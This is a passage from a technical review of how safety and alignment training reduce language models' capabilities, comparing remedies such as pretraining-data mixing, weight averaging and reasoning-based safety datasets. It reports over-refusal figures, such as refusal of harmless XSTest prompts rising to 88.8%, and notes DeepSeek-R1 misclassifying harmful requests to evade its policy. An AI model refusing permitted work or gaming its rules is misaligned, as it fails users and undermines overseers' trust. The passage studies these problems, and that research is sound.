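| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Some of the loss on other tests may have come from a change in answer style. SFT alone cut the DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8 when the prompt had no solved examples, but did not lower it when the prompt included them. A correct answer written as a full sentence scores lower because it overlaps less with a two-word reference answer, and solved examples show the model which format to use. PPO's losses are harder to explain this way because they remained even with examples in the prompt.

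InstructGPT lost abilities in alignment training that taught it almost nothing about refusing. During that training, contractors put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, and the finished models carried out most harmful requests. The alignment tax therefore did not come from safety training.

### Adding pretraining data to the update

OpenAI's remedy was to keep training on the original pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The resulting method, PPO-ptx, maximises

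$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi_\phi}\!\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\bigl[\log \pi_\phi(x)\bigr]$$

Here π_φ is the model in training, π^SFT is the model after SFT, and r is the score from the reward model. The β term is a KL penalty, which discourages answers to which the SFT model assigns low probability. The γ term rewards the model for predicting pretraining text well. For each small batch, the training program computes a PPO gradient and a pretraining gradient, then adds γ times the pretraining gradient to the PPO gradient. This is the weighted sum from multi-task learning, with no projection.

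Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, or about two million in total. They chose γ by trying a range of values on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Values of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP, though higher values also lowered the reward. The same setting worked at all three model sizes. Because SQuAD and DROP guided the choice of γ, the other benchmarks are a fairer test. On translation, the largest model regained about three quarters of what it had lost under PPO, and on HellaSwag it scored higher than GPT-3.

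Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as a substitute for mixing in pretraining data. Even at 100 times the default β, the small model did not fully recover on SQuAD and DROP, and its reward fell sharply. The penalty may have failed because its formula compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, so it can miss drift on other kinds of text. The pretraining term covers that text directly.

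When the prompt contained no solved examples, PPO-ptx raised the largest model's DROP score only from 13.1 to 15.2, far below GPT-3's 27.5. It also weakened some of the benefits of alignment, particularly in the smallest model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, PPO had raised the share of true answers from 31.2% to 54.6% at 1.3 billion parameters, but adding pretraining data lowered it to 29.7%. At 175 billion parameters, the share fell only from 75.5% to 71.2%, and contractors' preferences barely changed.

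### Whether larger models escape the tax

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic trained its models for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of each pair, and Anthropic trained the preference model on these choices. Bai and colleagues did not mix in pretraining data.

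Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and language. Small models did worse after RLHF. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no solved examples, and did as well as before when it contained some. The gains extended to every benchmark except TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. RLHF also improved the programming of models that had first trained on code. They suggested that larger models are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, and warned that studies of small models alone could mislead.

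In InstructGPT, larger models did not consistently lose less. With solved examples in the prompt, PPO lowered the SQuAD scores of the 1.3-, 6- and 175-billion-parameter models by 10.8, 10.0 and 17.8 points. The largest model also lost the most on DROP and translation. It had higher scores to begin with, and the two laboratories used different data, training settings and mostly different benchmarks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. Still, 175 billion parameters were not enough to prevent a large loss. Bai and colleagues' tests also predate long chains of thought, and Huang and colleagues later reported a safety tax in a 32-billion-parameter model, between the two sizes that had gained from RLHF.

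### Averaging the weights

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared the available remedies on the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA. They first trained it to follow instructions, then applied RLHF using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their main RLHF method was rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model is trained on it. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily. Common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell, so a test early in training would have shown a gain.

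The remedies included stopping early, penalising movement away from the original weights, LoRA, and penalising changes in the model's outputs. All of them reduced the tax, but all of them also reduced the reward. The best trade-off in almost every comparison came from averaging the weights before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the aligned one. If a weight was 0.30 before training and 0.50 afterwards, α = 0.5 gives 0.40. Trying several values of α traces a curve between the two models, and the developer can choose a point on it. One training run is enough for the whole curve, whereas mixing data requires a new run for each ratio.

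The quadratic expansion used for forgetting gives one reason averaging might do well. Suppose the loss on the old ability is lowest at θ₀, the alignment loss is lowest at θ, and both are quadratic along the line between them. Moving a fraction α of the way from θ₀ to θ does α² of the damage of the full move but brings 1 − (1 − α)² of its alignment gain.

| α | Share of the damage | Share of the alignment gain |
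|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 96% |

If the old ability's loss slopes upwards at θ₀, some of the damage grows in proportion to α and the trade-off is less favourable. Benchmark scores can also behave differently from losses, because a model may switch suddenly from complying to refusing as α changes.

Lin and colleagues offered a different explanation. In their simplified theory, a model relies on features, each of which fails with some probability. If two models solve similar tasks with different features, their average can use both sets, which are unlikely to all fail together. Averaging brings no such benefit when the tasks have nothing in common. They reasoned that language tasks share the most in a network's early layers, for example in how those layers represent words. As expected, averaging only the first 8 of the 26 layers improved both the reward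 and the benchmark scores.

This led them to give the early, middle and late layers separate values of α. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, the method produced small gains in both reading comprehension, from 37.5 to 38.9, and the win rate in a comparison judged by GPT-4, from 8.1% to 9.3%.

Their practical advice is harder to apply. They recommend α = 0.2 and report that it reduces the tax without harming alignment. By their formula, this value would keep only a fifth of the change RLHF made, which seems too little to preserve its full effect. They may have meant 0.2 as the weight on the original model, so a developer should test both weightings.

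Lin and colleagues also tested adding pretraining data, using up to four times as much as the RLHF data. This beat weight averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. Their explanation is that the added text, about 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, may have contained little that exercised some abilities. A developer who wants to protect only mathematical reasoning has a much narrower target, which a modest set of problems might cover far better.

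### Both remedies in a 2026 retest

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind SAVeR², used both remedies as baselines for a gradient projection method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4o-mini. For the mixed-data baseline, they added 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of prompts with scored answers, and paired each prompt with its highest-scoring answer.

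Higher scores are better in the table below. The StrongREJECT score here measures how harmless the answers are after two automated attacks have reworded the requests. WildChat is the share of toxic requests from real users that the model refuses. MMLU tests academic knowledge, IFEval tests precise instruction-following, and AdvGLUE tests robustness to misleading changes in the input.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT | WildChat | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
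|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before safety training | 44.8 | 16.0 | 34.2 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 77.6 |
| Safety SFT | 90.5 | 64.2 | 34.2 | 72.0 | 57.3 | 69.5 |
| Safety SFT with general data | 70.4 | 26.6 | 23.6 | 69.9 | 53.4 | 75.4 |
| Safety SFT, then averaging | 66.7 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 72.6 | 61.7 | 73.8 |
| Llama, before safety training | 56.6 | 15.8 | 22.9 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Safety SFT | 97.3 | 50.0 | 24.6 | 70.0 | 57.1 | 41.9 |
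| Safety SFT with general data | 71.4 | 14.4 | 23.4 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 42.5 |
| Safety SFT, then averaging | 77.3 | 31.2 | 23.9 | 70.6 | 64.0 | 44.9 |

Averaging the weights restored much of the lost ability but removed a similar share of the safety gain. On Qwen, it reversed 63% of the loss on IFEval and 54% of the loss on AdvGLUE, while keeping 48% of the StrongREJECT gain and 61% of the WildChat gain. This result is less favourable than the quadratic estimate for α = 0.5, though Sun and colleagues do not state which α they used.

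The general data did worse overall. It recovered most of what Qwen had lost on AdvGLUE and all of what it had lost on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. But IFEval and MMLU scores fell further than under safety training alone, and the GPQA score dropped by more than ten points, to roughly the level of guessing. Safety training alone had not lowered the GPQA score, so the general examples probably caused that drop. PPO-ptx used text from the model's own pretraining, whereas the UltraFeedback answers came from other models, so adding them introduced a new task as much as it preserved existing abilities.

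Adding general data also made the safety training less effective. Both runs included the same 10,000 refusals and went through the data three times, so a shortage of refusals doesn't explain why the mixed run was less safe. UltraFeedback's high-scoring answers presumably teach the model to do what the user asks, which works against refusing. The effect was even stronger with DPO. On Llama, DPO on safety data alone raised the StrongREJECT score from 56.6 to 97.7, but with general data added, the score reached only 57.3.

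Sun and colleagues tried only one mixing ratio, with equal numbers of safety and general examples. Adding the general data raised the number of input tokens from 4.0 million to 25.2 million, so the safety examples made up only about 16% of the total. If the training program averaged the loss over all tokens, as is common, the general data would have dominated most updates. A search like OpenAI's might have found a better ratio, perhaps with 1,000 or 2,000 general examples, that kept much more of the safety gain. The retest therefore gives only one point on each remedy's trade-off curve, and a method that beats both points may not beat the remedies at other settings.

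Their summary measure makes the remedies look worse than the individual scores do. It averages the percentage changes from the starting scores on ten benchmarks. Qwen's WildChat score quadrupled from a low base, which accounts for 30 of the 34 points that plain safety training scores. Weight averaging scores 22 points and data mixing scores 9, largely because they reduced that gain. None of the ten benchmarks measures over-refusal, since Sun and colleagues used only the harmful prompts in XSTest. They report no error bars, and they give Qwen's GPQA score after safety training as 34.2% in one place and 33.0% in another.

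The retest also provides little evidence about mathematical reasoning. Both starting models are chat models, and Llama's GPQA score was near chance from the beginning. Sun and colleagues ran mathematics tests on Qwen, but only to compare ordinary safety training with their projection method.

### Mixing and merging for reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models mix safety examples with other data, usually choosing the proportions by trial. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model for mathematics and web search whose SFT data combined safety examples with mathematics, code, science and dialogue. When long reasoning made up too much of the data, the model became worse at following instructions, so its developers adjusted the proportions repeatedly. Adding as much reasoning data as possible to protect reasoning can therefore harm instruction following.

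Finding a good data mixture may take less work than expected. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes tuning the mathematics data and the code data separately and then combining the two mixtures, which preserved the gains in both. If safety data behaved the same way, a developer could tune it separately too. But it may not, because long, careful reasoning helps with both mathematics and code, while a refusal can be a single sentence.

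Fine-tuning on more safety data does not necessarily weaken reasoning. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models after fine-tuning on two published safety datasets, STAR-1 with 1,000 examples and RealSafe with 15,000. At 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on MATH-500, the 2024 AIME and LiveCodeBench was 58.9% with STAR-1 and 58.3% with RealSafe. At 32 billion, it was 70.6% with STAR-1 and 72.3% with RealSafe. RealSafe also reduced the success rate of attacks from about 19% to between 3% and 5%. The datasets also differ in content, so the comparison cannot show the effect of size alone.

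The same study's method used 1,000 safety examples alongside harmless ones. It matched or exceeded the average reasoning accuracy of both rival methods. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained this way refused 6.7% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 34% to 36% for the other two. The harmless examples may have reduced these refusals, but the safety examples also differed. SAVeR² tests mixed data more directly.

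The quality of the safety examples can matter more than their share. *DataRx* (2026) reports experiments that added safety data while training chat models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A larger share of examples from the BeaverTails dataset made the models less safe. A small number of examples from another dataset, Aegis, sharply reduced the success of attacks, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The paper suggests that the BeaverTails examples were noisy and that the models overfitted to the narrow range of risks in Aegis. A search over mixing ratios can therefore give different answers for different safety datasets.

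Recent merging methods are more selective, as Lin and colleagues were in using separate values of α. *SafeMERGE* (2025) takes chat models that training on a specific task has made less safe, and merges only some of their layers with those of a safer model. For Llama-3.1 trained on GSM8K, merging 29 LoRA layers raised accuracy slightly, to 78.5%, and made the model less harmful than the original chat model. GSM8K problems need only short solutions, so this is weak evidence about models that reason for thousands of tokens.

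*ReasonAny* (2026) applies merging to such models. Its safety experts are Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 chat models trained with LoRA on safety data, and its reasoning experts are mostly DeepSeek-R1 distillations of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning model never goes through safety fine-tuning, which avoids the sequential training that causes forgetting, but the two experts' weights may still interfere when merged. Lin and colleagues' theory would predict the greatest benefit when the experts' tasks are similar, but solving a competition problem has little in common with refusing a harmful request.

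## A thousand refusals and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model

*SafeChain* (2025) introduced a safety dataset with long chains of thought and reported that two small DeepSeek distillations kept their mathematics and coding performance after training on it. Huang and colleagues set out to check this result in the experiment that gave the safety tax its name. They fine-tuned a larger model, s1.1-32B, on a thousand examples from that dataset and, in a separate run, on a thousand much blunter refusals. Reasoning accuracy fell by 7 points in the first run and 31 in the second.

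Huang and colleagues named the blunter dataset DirectRefusal. Its harmful questions and refusals come from an existing collection based on BeaverTails, and they put the same thought before every refusal: "I should not answer this question!" The SafeChain examples are also refusals of harmful questions, but the thoughts are long and vary with each question. In one example, a request for classified details of FBI investigations is followed by several paragraphs about the user's possible motives, the law and the harm that could follow.

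The training was otherwise the same. Huang and colleagues used SFT with full fine-tuning for five passes through the data, with an initial learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They downloaded finished reasoning models and ran only the safety stage themselves. On eight H200 processors, this stage took ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
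|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat model) | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B (after reasoning training) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B, then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B, then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

After fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, the model solved 4 AIME problems instead of 12, and 244 MATH-500 problems instead of 458. The loss of 8 AIME problems is a small count, but chance can't plausibly explain the loss of 214 on MATH-500. After fine-tuning on SafeChain, the model solved only 3 fewer AIME problems and 21 fewer MATH-500 problems.

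The DirectRefusal model also scored below the original chat model on all three benchmarks. Reasoning training had raised the average by 22.6 points, and ten minutes of safety training lowered it by 30.9. The model may have fallen below the chat model because a chat model works through a mathematics problem in its answer, while a reasoning model has learned to do most of that work in its thought. If the thought then shrinks to one sentence, the model may no longer do the work in either place.

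The safety comparison somewhat favours DirectRefusal. Its training questions and the test questions both come from BeaverTails, although the test questions were new to the model. SafeChain's training questions come from elsewhere, so part of the gap between 0.8% and 30.8% may be due to DirectRefusal's training questions being closer in style to the test.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Tiansheng Huang (the first author of the original study) and colleagues (2026) repeated the DirectRefusal run on the same model. The GPQA loss was almost the same, from 60.1% to 35.4%, but MATH-500 fell only to 74.4%. The average loss over the three original benchmarks was 16.5 points, about half the loss in the original study. The researchers capped thought and answer together at 5,000 tokens, which probably explains why the model scored only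 26.7% on AIME before fine-tuning. The cap doesn't explain why the fine-tuned model did so much better on MATH-500 this time.

### No fixed rate of exchange

Huang and colleagues repeated both runs on two other reasoning models, testing them only on GPQA and BeaverTails. LIMO-32B, like s1.1, learned to reason from a small set of worked solutions, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned from about 800,000 examples. The last column below shows the fall in harmful answers divided by the GPQA points lost.

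| Model and safety data | GPQA points lost | Fall in harmful answers (points) | Fall per GPQA point |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 23.2 | 59.6 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek distillation, DirectRefusal | 15.2 | 44.4 | 2.9 |
| LIMO-32B, DirectRefusal | 14.6 | 28.3 | 1.9 |
| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | 7.1 | 29.6 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek distillation, SafeChain | 1.0 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| LIMO-32B, SafeChain | 8.1 | −1.0 | none |

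If the same gain in safety always reduced reasoning by the same amount, the last column would be roughly constant. LIMO-32B lost 8 points in reasoning with SafeChain and became very slightly more harmful. The DeepSeek model lost only two GPQA questions and gained modestly in safety, so its ratio of 8.5 is very uncertain. That result is also closer to supporting *SafeChain*'s original claim than to refuting it, and it comes from the same family of models.

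Huang and colleagues suggested that the DeepSeek model lost little accuracy on SafeChain because a related DeepSeek model had written the dataset's thoughts, so the text was already close to its own. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* offers another explanation, that reasoning ability learned from 800,000 examples is more robust than ability learned from 1,000. In its experiments, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation kept its accuracy across many training settings, while s1.1-3B consistently lost some. The DirectRefusal results don't fit the second explanation well. The DeepSeek model lost 15.2 points there, slightly more than LIMO-32B, so heavy reasoning training did not protect it from a dataset very unlike its own writing.

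### What the design leaves open

Several features of the DirectRefusal run could each have caused the loss:

- The thoughts are very short and all the same, so the model may learn to think less about everything.
- The model would rarely write these thoughts and refusals itself. Text with low probability produces large gradients, and the resulting changes may spill over into other abilities.
- Full fine-tuning at this learning rate may move the weights too far, whatever the examples contain.
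- No reasoning examples are present, so nothing corrects the damage as it happens.

The comparison with SafeChain can't separate these causes because the two datasets differ in the length, variety and source of the thoughts, and in the questions asked. Both runs used the same learning rate and no reasoning data, so neither factor can explain why the results differed, but either could have contributed to both losses.

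Huang and colleagues did not vary the learning rate, the number of examples or the share of the weights that could change. They used only SFT, and noted that reinforcement learning might give different results. They also did not measure over-refusal or the length of the model's thoughts on the benchmarks. Training on a thousand harmless questions with equally short thoughts and ordinary answers would have been a useful control. If accuracy fell just as far, the cause would be the short thoughts rather than the refusals.

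### Evidence on shortened thinking

The original study contains one small hint about reasoning length. Asked for "the f word" in Spanish, s1.1-32B thought for more than 700 words and found a suitable vulgar verb. The SafeChain version thought for a few hundred words and failed to find it. The DirectRefusal version wrote its fixed sentence and refused. But this is only one question, and the safety training was supposed to make the model refuse it.

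Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, ran something close to the missing control. They trained four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate thought. The models often stopped producing thoughts, even on mathematics and programming problems, although nothing in the training data concerned harm. In several settings, accuracy remained high on the problems where a model still thought, so these models were reasoning less often but not much worse.

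Their method splits a benchmark score into two parts. Let v be the share of problems on which the model still thinks properly, a its accuracy on those, and b its accuracy on the rest:

$$\text{score} = v\,a + (1-v)\,b$$

The split matters because the DirectRefusal model's MATH-500 score of 48.8% fits two different explanations. If the model never thought properly (v = 0), its accuracy without thinking (b) was 48.8%. If it still thought on half the problems and got its usual 91.6% of those right, b was only 6%, which would look more like refusal than bad mathematics. The score does rule out the milder possibility that the model merely reverted to the chat model's way of answering on some problems, because a mixture of 91.6% and the chat model's 65.2% cannot come to 48.8%.

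Twist and colleagues count a thought as valid if it is complete and not empty. DirectRefusal's fixed sentence would pass that test, so anyone applying the method here would also have to record the thought's length. They also found that they could prevent much of the collapse by excluding the place where the thought is missing from the training loss, so that the model gets no reward for leaving the thought out. Excluding DirectRefusal's fixed sentence in the same way would test whether that sentence causes the damage.

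If short thoughts in the safety data were enough to damage reasoning, empty ones should damage it more. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* tested this with 1,000 harmful prompts, each paired with an empty thought and the same one-line refusal. Other runs instead used short thoughts from GPT-4o or longer ones from DeepSeek-R1. Every run also included 4,000 math problems with full solutions. The figures below are average accuracies over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench.

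| Model | Before safety training | Empty thoughts | Short thoughts | Longer thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | 58.4 | 58.9 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek distillation, 32B | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| s1.1-3B | 23.9 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| s1.1-14B | 51.2 | 49.9 | 44.8 | 48.3 |

Training on empty thoughts lowered scores by at most 1.5 points, and on both s1.1 models it did less damage than training on short ones. Perhaps an empty thought is so distinctive that a model learns it as a separate response to harmful requests. Consistent with this, a model trained this way in the study left its thought empty when it recognised a harmful request but could still think when it did not. The mathematics solutions may have made the distinction easier to learn by showing that other questions still need long thought.

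Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, got the opposite result from a similar test. They removed the thoughts from each model's self-generated refusals but kept them in the harmless examples. Average reasoning accuracy fell from 67.6% with the full refusals to 64.1% without the thoughts in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, and from 44.0% to 42.0% in Qwen3-0.6B. They suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilises the model, but acknowledge that the test does not isolate this cause.

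Reasoning can degrade even when the safety data contains long thoughts, so short thoughts can't be the only cause. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, trained Qwen3-8B on SafeChain, and its accuracy fell from 57.3% to 52.3% on GPQA and from 77.5% to 66.3% on AIME 2024. With STAR-1, whose thoughts run to several paragraphs, GPQA accuracy was unchanged but AIME accuracy fell to 71.3%.

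The strongest evidence that the shortness of the thoughts is not the whole explanation comes from DirectRefusal itself. Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B rewrite the thoughts and refusals in its own words before training on them. One rewritten thought, "For safety, I must not answer this question", is only two words longer than the original. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks was 57.8% before this training, 18.5% after training on the original data, and 48.7% after training on the rewritten data. Most of the loss disappeared even though the thoughts stayed short. However, the rewriting changed more than the source of the text, because the thoughts now varied from one example to the next and the answers changed too.

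The same experiments suggest that outright refusal may explain much of the drop in mathematics scores. Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered every harmless prompt in XSTest. After DirectRefusal, it answered about half, and its outputs relied heavily on the fixed phrase. Xie and colleagues think that repetition of such phrases also explains why the model's MATH-500 outputs had so few words in common with those of the original model. If so, the model lost some of its mathematics points by refusing to answer. They inspected the XSTest outputs, but they don't report how often the model refused mathematics problems. Reading a few dozen of the failed MATH-500 answers would probably show whether refusals contributed to the drop.

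### The size of the update and the missing reasoning data

The original experiment used a learning rate 2.5 times the highest tried in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. With an optimiser such as AdamW, each weight moves a distance roughly proportional to the learning rate. If the weights moved 2.5 times as far in the same direction, the quadratic estimate of forgetting would predict about six times the damage. This could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, though they also differ in models and data. Lee and colleagues trained several models on DirectRefusal with LoRA, which restricts the update, and most lost little reasoning ability.

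The number of examples matters too. When Xie and colleagues increased the DirectRefusal data for s1.1-7B from 100 examples to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. More examples also mean more training steps, so this result doesn't show whether the extra data or the larger change to the model's weights caused the drop. The exact figures are uncertain, because what appears to be the same 600-example setting scored 29.0% in their next experiment. Most of the thousand examples seem to have been unnecessary. Ten cut harmful answers on BeaverTails from 55.1% to 5.7%, and the full thousand lowered the rate only a little further, to 1.2%.

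Leaving out reasoning data seems to matter less by itself. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* repeated its runs without the 4,000 mathematics problems and found no significant drop in reasoning performance, although over-refusal became harder to control. The study attributes the lack of a drop to the small number of training steps. These runs excluded the empty thoughts and used only the lower learning rates. Reasoning data may well matter more when the updates are large, because there is more damage to correct.

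### An "unavoidable trade-off"

Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. They found a trade-off in most of their runs, but showing that it is unavoidable would require ruling out every reasonable choice of data and settings. They tried only two datasets at one setting, whereas Xin and colleagues tested a range of weightings and learning rates to produce their trade-off curves.

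Huang and colleagues modelled their pipeline on DeepSeek-R1's. The last stage of R1's training rewarded correct reasoning as well as harmlessness, and the model's AIME score was slightly higher by the end of it. Their simplified version kept the order of the stages but dropped the reasoning reward, the part most likely to prevent the loss of reasoning ability.

The rewritten refusals are a counterexample on the original model. In Xie and colleagues' tests, s1.1-32B averaged 68.4% on the three original benchmarks and GSM8K before safety training, 47.0% after training on the original DirectRefusal data, and 60.1% after training on the rewritten version. Both runs used SFT and had the same order of stages, but the rewritten data avoided about 13 of the 21 points lost with the original. Safety was only slightly worse, with harmful answers on BeaverTails rising from 0.5% with the original data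 to 2.7% with the rewritten data.

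## Safety examples that contain reasoning

DirectRefusal may have harmed s1.1-32B by teaching it to answer without thinking. If so, safety examples should include reasoning about the request before the refusal. Several groups built such datasets in 2025, and two of them adapted a method that OpenAI published in December 2024 for its o-series models.

### Deliberative alignment

Earlier methods used a written safety policy only to label or score training answers, which left the model to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the model the text of the policy and training it to reason over that text. The procedure has four steps:

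1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Collect prompts sorted by safety category. For each one, put the relevant policy in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and have a reasoning model write a thought and an answer. A reward model that can also read the policy then filters the results.
3. Delete the policy from the prompts and run SFT on what remains. The thoughts still refer to rules that the prompt no longer contains, so the model must learn the rules to reproduce the thoughts.
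4. Continue with reinforcement learning, again using a reward model that can read the policy.

Steps 2 and 3 resemble Askell and colleagues' context distillation, except that the model also learns the reasoning that leads from the policy to the answer. In OpenAI's example, a user asks, in a simple letter-substitution cipher, how to take payments that police cannot trace. The o1 model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

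OpenAI reported that o1 balanced refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless XSTest prompts better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The announcement gives no mathematics or science scores from before and after safety training, so it doesn't show whether that training degraded o1's reasoning.

### Four public datasets

SafeChain, the first of the four, took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and had DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distillation answer each one five times. It kept a prompt only if a moderation model judged all five answers safe, then picked one of the five at random, leaving 40,000 examples. The filter may explain why SafeChain improves safety only modestly, since it discards the prompts that a reasoning model sometimes answers harmfully, which are the ones the model most needs to learn from.

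In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied OpenAI's idea with public materials. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, leaving 41,000. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, based partly on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1 received each request with the relevant policy and wrote a thought and an answer. GPT-4o then graded the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples earned full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000 while keeping topics and sources balanced.

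Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes used a policy to evade the rules by assigning a harmful request to a more lenient category. They therefore chose requests that plainly called for refusal and replaced the policies with a short instruction telling the model to look for risks while thinking and to refuse clearly if it found any. After discarding answers without an explicit refusal, they had a dataset of 10,000 direct requests and 5,000 jailbreaks, with no harmless prompts.

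The shortest examples come from In, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *R1-ACT*. They found that DeepSeek distillations could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as chat models when asked directly, yet still fulfilled many of the harmful ones. Their examples therefore add an explicit judgement of harm to the usual pattern of thought:

| Part of the example | Harmful request | Harmless request |
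|---|---|---|
| Understanding | One sentence restating the task | One sentence restating the task |
| Assessment | One sentence judging the request harmful, with a reason | One sentence judging the request harmless, with a reason |
| Solution | A fixed sentence that ends the thought | Reasoning about how to do the task |
| Answer | Empty | A full, helpful answer |

GPT-4o generated the assessments, and DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter model generated most of the rest. Xie and colleagues count 859 harmful and 100 harmless examples in the released dataset. The examples average 171 tokens, compared with 359 in STAR-1 and 1,052 in SafeChain.

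### Reasoning scores before and after

STAR-1, RealSafe-R1 and R1-ACT all tested their data on DeepSeek distillations. The table shows average reasoning accuracy before and after safety training. The three papers used different benchmarks and test settings, so only the change within each cell is meaningful.

| Model size | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 | R1-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 44.2 → 43.0 | 40.8 → 38.8 | 36.1 → 36.3 |
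| 7B | 60.4 → 57.4 | 59.5 → 58.5 | 72.6 → 69.5 |
| 8B | 56.3 → 55.2 | 55.4 → 54.6 | 58.1 → 59.8 |
| 14B | 70.2 → 68.8 | 68.0 → 69.1 | 74.4 → 74.6 |
| 32B | 74.8 → 76.1 | 71.0 → 69.9 | Not tested |

The largest loss was about three points, and the safety gains were large. STAR-1 raised the average share of safe answers from 36–68%, depending on the model, to 90–96%. R1-ACT cut compliance with harmful requests from 75–79% to 10–17%. With RealSafe-R1, the average harmfulness score on plain StrongREJECT requests fell to zero at every model size, though some jailbreaks still worked.

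The RealSafe-R1 figures above are averages of MATH-500, AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench scores. Zhang and colleagues also include TruthfulQA in their average. TruthfulQA scores rose by 3 to 8 points, so including them turned small reasoning losses into apparent gains at three of the five model sizes. LiveCodeBench scores fell by 0.6 to 3.6 points at all five sizes, and this consistency suggests that programming ability did decline slightly.

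Some individual scores rose or fell more than STAR-1's averages did. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 5.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.5 on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 5.0 and 7.4 points on the same tests. Wang, Tu and colleagues scored only one answer to each question, so chance could account for much of these changes.

Over-refusal was a much clearer problem for RealSafe-R1. XSTest includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's outright refusal rate on these prompts rose from 8.4% to 88.8%, and the 32-billion-parameter model's rose from 4.8% to 18.8%. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score rose slightly, from 93.7% to 94.9%. A poor XSTest score is therefore weak evidence that refusals caused a drop in mathematics performance.

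Harmless examples reduce over-refusal but can weaken safety. Wang, Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless variants of STAR-1's requests and added up to 915 of them to the training data. Across two models, the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Average reasoning accuracy rose by about a point.

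### The same training with and without thoughts

Only a comparison with similar examples that lack thoughts can show whether the thoughts in these datasets kept the losses small. *SafeChain* includes such a comparison, using a second dataset with the same 40,000 prompts but ordinary answers from GPT-3.5. The last column below shows the share of safe answers.

| Model and training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | StrongREJECT |
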